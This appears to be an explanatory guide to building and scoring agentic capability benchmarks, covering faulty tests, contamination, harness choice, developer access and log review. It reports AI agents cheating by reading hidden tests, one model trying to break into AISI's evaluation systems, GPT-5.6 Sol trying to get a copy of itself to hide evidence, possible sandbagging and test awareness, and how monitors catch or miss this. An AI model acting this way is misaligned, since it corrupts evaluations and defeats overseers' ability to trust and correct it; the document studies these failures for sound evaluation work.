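"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged booking database. The do-nothing agent passed because the scorer only compared the final database with the correct one. A real agent that scored 45% on the airline tasks might therefore have shown very little skill. A do-nothing agent is easy to run, so evaluators should run one before they test a real agent. They could fix tasks like these by also checking that the agent correctly explains the refusal to the customer.

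Scorers can also mark correct work as wrong. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, to measure coding ability. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the change was made. The scorer then runs tests that the agent never sees, some to check the agent's change and others to check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from the original SWE-bench, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems.

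This review missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

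| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so an agent that writes a working function under another name fails. Another problem comes from a repair that fixed three faults in a mathematics program. The tests cover all three, but only one is in the description, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

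The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI chose to audit, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so a model that was better at programming had little room left to score higher.

### Contamination

Models can sometimes pass even the faulty problems because they saw the answers in training. The presence of test material in training data, called contamination, is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified because the projects, bug reports and fixes are all public.

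OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from about the right version of the software and predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behavior.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the set, using up to 15 turns to find out what they could recall. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to recall details of both, including the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had the answers, so it could have leaked them to the models. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest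 cases and manually reviewed the examples it published.

The experiment doesn't establish how many points contamination added to any model's score. But contamination is especially misleading when the tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply a function name that the tests require but the task doesn't mention. It can then outscore a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized the repair. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Evaluators who write their own tasks can reduce the risk by keeping them private, and METR asked contributors to its suite not to post tasks or solutions on the public web.

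The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had many of the same faults. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The reviewers found overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, as well as misleading instructions and tests so weak that an unfinished repair could pass.

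The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20% of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from weak tests, and others from correct guesses about what the tests check, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the model can properly do 80% of the work.

OpenAI suggests that the problem is partly where such tasks come from. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't design them to be fair to someone who missed the discussion. The company now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. That would cost more than collecting old code fixes, but AI agents can now do much of the checking.

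### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026, METR's suite was nearly saturated, with too few tasks left that the best agents couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough when agents failed at most tasks longer than an hour or two, but by February agents were succeeding at much longer ones.

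METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise a time horizon becomes when a suite has few tasks that the model can't solve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The five it never solved provide very little evidence about the upper limit of its ability.

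In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. An evaluator could still use the suite to show that an agent had passed a threshold of a few hours, but not to rule out that it could do week-long jobs.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, some of the tasks added to the suite would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

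*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year. The 3.6-month figure is closer to the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR had calculated for the period since 2023.

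The new suite extends past the old 16-hour limit, which makes it much more useful for thresholds that concern days of work. But the human times for the added tasks are again estimates, according to Newsroom America, so the figure of a working week could be far off. A steady doubling time is less sensitive to such errors. If experts overestimated every task by the same factor, all the time horizons would be too long, but the growth rate would be the same. Overestimating the longest tasks by a larger factor would distort the growth rate too.

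Models did worse on the tasks that need judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design could presumably meet the bar without being one METR would want to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

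METR had already used tasks of both kinds in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, where the result is easy to measure. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

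Judgment tasks are harder to build and score than software repairs. A hidden test gives the same result each time, but two researchers may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and either may change their mind after trying it. An evaluator can have several experts score each answer blind, with human answers included for comparison. This is slow, and the scores still reflect those experts' preferences. It also produces a rating instead of a time, so an evaluator can't add these tasks directly to the time-horizon calculation.

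The gap matters for thresholds about automating AI research, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code for them. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training them to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weaker results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

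## Running the agent under fair and stated conditions

Once the tasks and scoring are ready, the evaluator has to choose which version of the model to test and which harness to put around it. The claim in the worked example fixes the tools, the spending limit and the number of runs, but it leaves these two choices open, and both can change the result. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its task suite, although in theory the runs need only about a day. Much of the remaining time goes into setting up the agent, repairing what breaks and checking the results.

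### From access to the final runs

The evaluator needs access to the right version of the model. A developer may have an early copy from partway through training, the version it plans to release, and a version without safeguards. The developer can also change the released model after testing begins, in which case the result applies to a model that nobody uses. For models with published weights, METR looks for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, because many of METR's tasks are private.

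In the next step, elicitation, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures caused by the setup rather than the model. One harness it usually uses, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In another, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so using one harness for every model could disadvantage some of them.

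The evaluator should then freeze the harness and move to a separate, larger test set. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the harness on the test tasks will gradually build their own knowledge of the answers into it. The Decoder reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

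METR launches six independent runs of each task in the test set, or about 1,000 runs in total. That figure is loose, since six runs of all 228 tasks would be 1,368. It often has to restart some runs because the software that manages them fails or a task needs fixing.

Evaluators need a rule for telling these breakdowns from the agent's own failures. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, exclude runs lost to a technical fault but score runs as usual when they reach a limit on steps, time or output. This seems right, since wasting time is the agent's own failure, whereas a computer crash prevents the agent from being tested.

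Some faults are harder to notice because the run appears to finish normally. When METR (2026) tried two commercial harnesses in February, it read the logs from tasks on which they did much worse than its own. The scorer had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the coding benchmark, two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a programming tool from the one the scorer used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the program with its version, and the scorer then crashed.

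Reading only the failed runs biases the result upward, because corrections can only raise the score. METR found seven faulty tasks this way when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" and kept the lower figure as its main result. Leaving out the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the faults had not made the newer model look worse by comparison.

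Evaluators also need to consider whether the agent has internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs on SWE-bench Verified, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access and downloaded the published fix in 71% of runs. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off all network access except to the model itself. Cutting off access makes sense for old public bugs, but it would be unfair to an agent whose real work involves looking things up. Evaluators need to review each remaining suspicious run before they trust the score.

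### Checking the token budget

Evaluators limit how many tokens an agent can use, mostly because of cost. In the worked example, 250 runs at up to $600 each could cost $150,000. But if the limit is too low, the agent may fail a task it would have finished with more tokens.

METR checks whether a larger budget would raise the score by recalculating the score at every smaller budget, counting any run that had not finished by that point as a failure. Suppose an agent scores 56% with a budget of 8 million tokens, and would have scored 40% with 2 million and 55% with 4 million. The score has nearly leveled off, so a larger budget probably wouldn't help much. If the score had instead risen from 55% to 70% over the last 4 million tokens, the evaluator should raise the limit and run the tasks again. A sudden jump at the end can be misleading, because some agents submit whatever they have when reminded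 that they are almost out of tokens.

When METR tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, performance was still rising at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the budget to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million tokens per run, partly because the interface METR used to access it made the harness use more tokens for each action. Its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Equal token budgets therefore don't always give models an equal chance, and evaluators should check how performance changes with the number of tokens for each combination of model and harness.

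### One model with two scores

OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the result depends heavily on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, reports the same 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games solved.

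These are the best results for each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The gap remains when the settings match:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

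The two harnesses differ in what information the model can retain. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and to summarize long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

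ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so their results can be compared directly. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. This is closer to how people use Astra, since OpenAI's products use the same features.

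For a capability threshold, the higher score usually matters more. If a policy had required safeguards at 90% on this benchmark, an evaluator using only the standard harness would have wrongly ruled out the capability. The lower score is better for measuring progress between models. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but according to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness. Sol's 7.8% matches the score OpenAI had earlier reported for the standard harness. Comparing it with Astra's 62.7% would be fairer, assuming the standard harness didn't change in between, and would still show an enormous improvement.

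ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so it is hard to tell whether Astra, under the standard harness, really does better with no reasoning than with a little. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the costs listed for Astra in the table range from about $17,000 to $50,000. An evaluator who kept to the cap might have got lower scores.

### How much the harness usually matters

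The harness made much less difference when METR moved its task suite from Vivaria, the software it had built for running evaluations, to Inspect, a system from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new suite with both:

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
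| o3 | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the older suite, where METR compared five models, GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria by more than chance would explain. METR thinks something about Vivaria's harness, possibly its prompts, suited them slightly better. But o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 minutes without it, a small difference compared with the margins of error.

Commercial harnesses made little difference to measured performance. METR found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, or between GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and in Triframe. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared to do much worse in Codex, with a time horizon below an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for that comparison. Codex and Claude Code are mainly for users who check in as the agent works. METR's tasks have no such user, yet GPT-5 in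 Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work.

Some published comparisons find larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. But most such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical reruns on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

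Liu and Han compared changing the harness with running the same one again. They tested seven models in three harnesses, including Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same one. No harness was consistently best, but the choice made a difference for particular models. With one Qwen model, a harness called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led one of the others by 14 points.

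These results suggest that two competent harnesses often give similar scores, but that a harness that removes something a particular model relies on can greatly lower that model's score. That would explain why the results on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard harness discards reasoning during long games, differ so much from those in METR's comparison.

Effects that vary by model are a problem for rankings. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how well rankings would hold up under new conditions. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with a fixed harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

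Adding tasks can't fully solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would approach

> M ÷ (M + H/n)

where M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, H is the variation due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and n is the number of harnesses. If M is 2 and H is 1, one harness gives a maximum of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Four harnesses raise it to 2 ÷ 2.25, or 0.89. Most of the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues list in detail had only two harnesses, and they estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability of the model rankings.

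Evaluators can use one well-chosen harness to test whether a particular deployed agent meets a threshold, because the result only has to describe that agent. They should try several harnesses before making a claim about the model.

### What evaluators need from the developer

Outsiders can choose their own harness, but they depend on the developer for much else. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

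| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers to queries, visible reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, available tools, outline of training data and internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of possible outputs | Detailed internal test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
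| AL3 | The model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and logs, detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

Testing a version of the model without safeguards helps evaluators because refusal and inability can both produce a score of zero. Visible reasoning can show which happened, or that the agent misunderstood the instructions. Further training on similar tasks may bring out an ability that no prompt did. Access to output probabilities lets evaluators estimate from fewer samples how often a model would give a certain answer.

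Technical help can also prevent failures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. This covers most of the model access in AL1. OpenAI knew from its own products which settings worked best with the model, which an outsider might take weeks to discover.

Time is often the scarcest resource. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes 20 days as appropriate for most model evaluations. But the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, and METR had ten business days with the more recent Opus 5.5. A short deadline leaves little time to build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs.

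Developers may limit access because output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, a version without safeguards could help an attacker, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could provide AL2 now, since evaluators can do most of the work at that level while the model stays on the developer's servers. The case for AL3 is less certain because its benefits have appeared mainly in studies of open models, and as of January no external evaluator had tried it on a closed one.

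Limited access weakens a negative finding much more than a positive one. If an agent genuinely completes a dangerous task through the ordinary public interface, better access is very unlikely to show that it lacks the capability. If the agent fails, an evaluator with little access often can't tell why, and deliberate underperformance is especially hard to rule out without seeing the model's reasoning.

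A negative finding can depend on assurances from the developer. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research or of surviving and spreading on its own. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance, and that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and acknowledged that it had not independently verified them. If OpenAI had known of a technique that drastically improved performance and not shared it, the measured time horizon could have been far too low.

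### What every result should state

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require the model, harness version, dataset version and a hash of the environment, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. For a claim about a capability threshold, readers also need to know how hard the evaluator tried and what might have held the agent back. A result should state:

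- the exact model version, its reasoning effort and which safeguards were on
- the harness and its version, including prompts, tools, memory settings and internet access
- the version of the task suite and its environment
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached them
- the number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined them
- which tasks the evaluator used for tuning, and any later changes to the harness
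- which runs the evaluator excluded, restarted or rescored, and why
- what access, time and help the developer gave, and which of its assurances nobody checked

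## Reading the logs and scoring the runs

When the runs finish, the evaluator has a 1 or a 0 for each one, and some of those scores are misleading. The evaluator has to read the logs to find out which. In these invented examples from the bank-statement task, the agent is supposed to stop a program from dropping the last transaction of any month that ends on a Sunday:

| What happened in the run | Score | What the evaluator should do |
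|---|---|---|
| The command line stopped responding after two commands | 0 | Repair the environment and run the task again |
| The agent misread the instruction and repaired months that begin on a Sunday | 0 | Keep the score, unless the instruction was ambiguous |
| The agent made changes almost at random until one worked | 1 | Keep the score, but check how often other runs pass |
| The agent found the hidden tests and copied the expected answers | 1 | Treat the run as cheating |
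| The agent was halfway through a sound repair when it ran out of tokens | 0 | Keep the score, but check whether a larger budget would help |

Tool-use errors and scoring bugs can substantially change published results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

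Kirgis and colleagues also studied the logs of 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that an agent could partly pass by doing nothing. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they left out the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was predictable, because they began by looking for tasks that nearly every model failed.

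The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal.

A failed run can include behaviour that is more serious than the failure and that the score doesn't show. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a run that would have scored an ordinary 0, on a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

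### Finding the runs to read

Nobody can read all the logs closely. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes evaluations that produce thousands of them, each dozens of pages long. METR therefore starts by flagging runs that might involve cheating, using keyword searches, language models and some manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores before METR calculates the time horizon.

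Keyword searches are easy to run but crude. METR has searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". Such a search will flag honest work on security tasks, where agents use some of these words constantly, and it may miss an agent that cheats without using any of them.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty with refusals. Models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks, and some of the logs showed agents declining to carry out key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because different models refused in different words. Some agents never openly refused and worked on something else instead.

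The evaluators then had a language model grade the logs for refusal, giving it definitions of four categories ranging from no refusal to complete refusal. At first, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the log, so they had to make clear in the prompt that the task was over. They also recommend making the model cite the passage that supports its answer, because these graders' answers sometimes include things that aren't in the log.

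Evaluators can also find runs worth reading without searching the text. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that passed in suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A very short passing run may mean the agent found a shortcut.

Anyone reviewing a flagged run needs to see the full instructions as well as the agent's actions. Looking up a solution online, for example, is cheating only if the task forbids it. Kirgis and colleagues report that missing information of this kind often prevents a useful review.

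Evaluators do much of the searching with two widely used tools, Docent and Inspect Scout. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes Docent as a platform that analyzes an agent's logs and explains which failures or environment problems are driving its results. Inspect Scout, an open-source program that Dubois and colleagues used for the refusal study, lets evaluators filter a collection of logs, run a language model over them and compare the model's answers with human labels. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on common benchmarks, used Docent on three benchmarks and found that agents often took shortcuts. Its log analysis also uncovered a major bug in a harness for τ-bench, and the researchers removed that harness from their results.

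### How often the flags are wrong

Reviewers can miss cheating, which makes the agent look more capable than it is, or mistake honest work for cheating, which makes it look less capable. For a dangerous capability, the second error may be worse, since it could lead an evaluator to conclude that the agent lacks a capability it has.

The published accuracy figures depend heavily on what the monitor is meant to detect. In the refusal study, the language model scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of real refusals it found. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and one of the researchers decided the correct answers used for scoring.

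Cheating is harder to detect. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 logs from 21 models, including 103 in which a model cheated unprompted. METR tested how well language models could pick out the bad runs among the 2,690 logs that people had reviewed. The best monitor for cheating had an AUROC of 0.96, which means there is a 96% chance that it rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. When METR allowed monitors to flag 5% of the honest runs, the best ones caught 80–90% of the bad runs.

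People still have to do a lot of checking. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 out of 1,000 runs. A monitor with this accuracy would catch 16 to 18 of them, but it would also flag about 49 of the 980 honest runs. Roughly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms, so reviewers who accepted every flag without checking would remove more honest runs than cheating ones. The two to four cheating runs it missed could also matter if they were on the suite's few very long tasks.

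Accuracy on new models may be lower. METR used keyword searches, surprising scores and language models to find its examples of cheating, so the collection probably underrepresents cheating that those methods tend to miss. It also contains no severe natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR had to prompt a model to sandbag, and the sandbagging was often obvious.

In METR's tests, reading a model's written reasoning made little difference for detecting cheating, because the cheating was visible in the model's actions or code. It was much more important for detecting sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that asking them about it afterwards was also unreliable.

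AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its own hacking evaluations, after testing it on cases that people had found by hand. Every model it examined had tried to cheat at least once. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor probably missed some cases. It also reviews logs by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that undetected cheating hasn't inflated those results, although it can't be certain.

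To estimate how much cheating they have missed, evaluators can read a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3% of the unflagged runs involved cheating, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with nearly 30 missed cases in 1,000 unflagged runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a manual check of a sample of the runs that Docent had flagged, which is a good way to measure false alarms but not missed cases.

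This checking is expensive, particularly when a language model has to read million-token logs several times. Kirgis and colleagues argue that it is still a better use of money than more runs. That seems right when the scores might be badly wrong, since more runs would only repeat the error. But Dubois and colleagues list how log length affects accuracy as an open question, and that question becomes more important as evaluators add tasks that take people days or weeks.

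### How to count a run that cheated

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, passes by cheating in three and fails in three. The evaluator can calculate the success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 ÷ 7 | 57% |
| Count them as successes | 7 ÷ 10 | 70% |

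The 40% figure is how often the agent, behaving as it does now, completes the task within the rules. It is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the agent but can't accept work obtained by cheating.

The agent succeeded in 57% of the seven runs in which it didn't cheat. Using that figure to estimate its honest ability assumes that it would have done as well in the other three runs without cheating. If the agent tends to cheat when it is stuck, 57% is too high.

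The 70% figure is how often the agent gets a passing score by any means, including shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues object to counting shortcuts as successes because a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist. Others argue that finding a shortcut shows real ability. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test environment may itself be evidence that the agent has reached it.

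None of these figures directly measures how often the agent would succeed if it could not cheat. For these ten runs, that rate would be between 40%, if it failed all three runs in which it had cheated, and 70%, if it succeeded in all three. The best way to find the rate is to close the loophole and run the task again.

Evaluators also need a rule for unsuccessful attempts to cheat. An agent might look for a leaked answer, fail to find one and then do the job properly. Counting that run as a failure makes sense if the evaluator wants to discourage cheating or measure trustworthy behavior, but it understates what the agent can do.

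### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended too much on how it treated cheating. METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, Sol exploited weaknesses in the environment to get hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

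METR calculated three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row shows the result from METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last row would put Sol far ahead of both. If a policy had required safeguards at 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would have been below the threshold with the standard method and above it with either of the other two.

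The estimates differ by much more than the success rates in the ten-run example because a time horizon depends on where the agent starts to fail as tasks get longer. METR's suite has few long tasks, so rescoring a few runs can move that point a long way. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the second row is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating runs as successes produces an estimate far above the 16 hours at which METR considers its suite unreliable.

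METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Even the standard estimate is too low if Sol could have done some of the tasks honestly but cheated anyway, and too high if the reviewers missed successful cheating. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might have cheated less under different instructions.

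METR still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This is a reasonable conclusion, because fully automating AI research would require much more than completing software tasks that take a day or two. But it is less independent than a successful measurement would have been, since some of the evidence came from OpenAI. The trend is also weak evidence about any one model, because evaluators run tests partly to find out whether a new model has departed from it. If the threshold had been a time horizon of 20 or 40 hours, METR's evidence would not have settled whether the model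 had crossed it.

METR drew some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, found cases of misconduct and reported them to METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. However, in some of those cases Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Transformer also reports that, in tests by the safety organization Apollo Research, Sol said that it was being tested much less often than its predecessor did. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so.

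METR warns that if a future model is caught misbehaving much less often, it may have learned to avoid detection. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, but more capable models may find methods that are harder to spot. Evaluators will need enough time to check for these methods, and AISI worries that faster model releases will make this difficult.

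### Work that passes the tests but isn't finished

Code that passes the hidden tests without cheating may still not be good enough for an employer, because those tests usually can't check whether it is readable or well documented.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a review of the whole piece of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's work with hidden tests written by those programmers. It then reviewed one run per task by hand, excluding runs in which the agent had found the original solution online.

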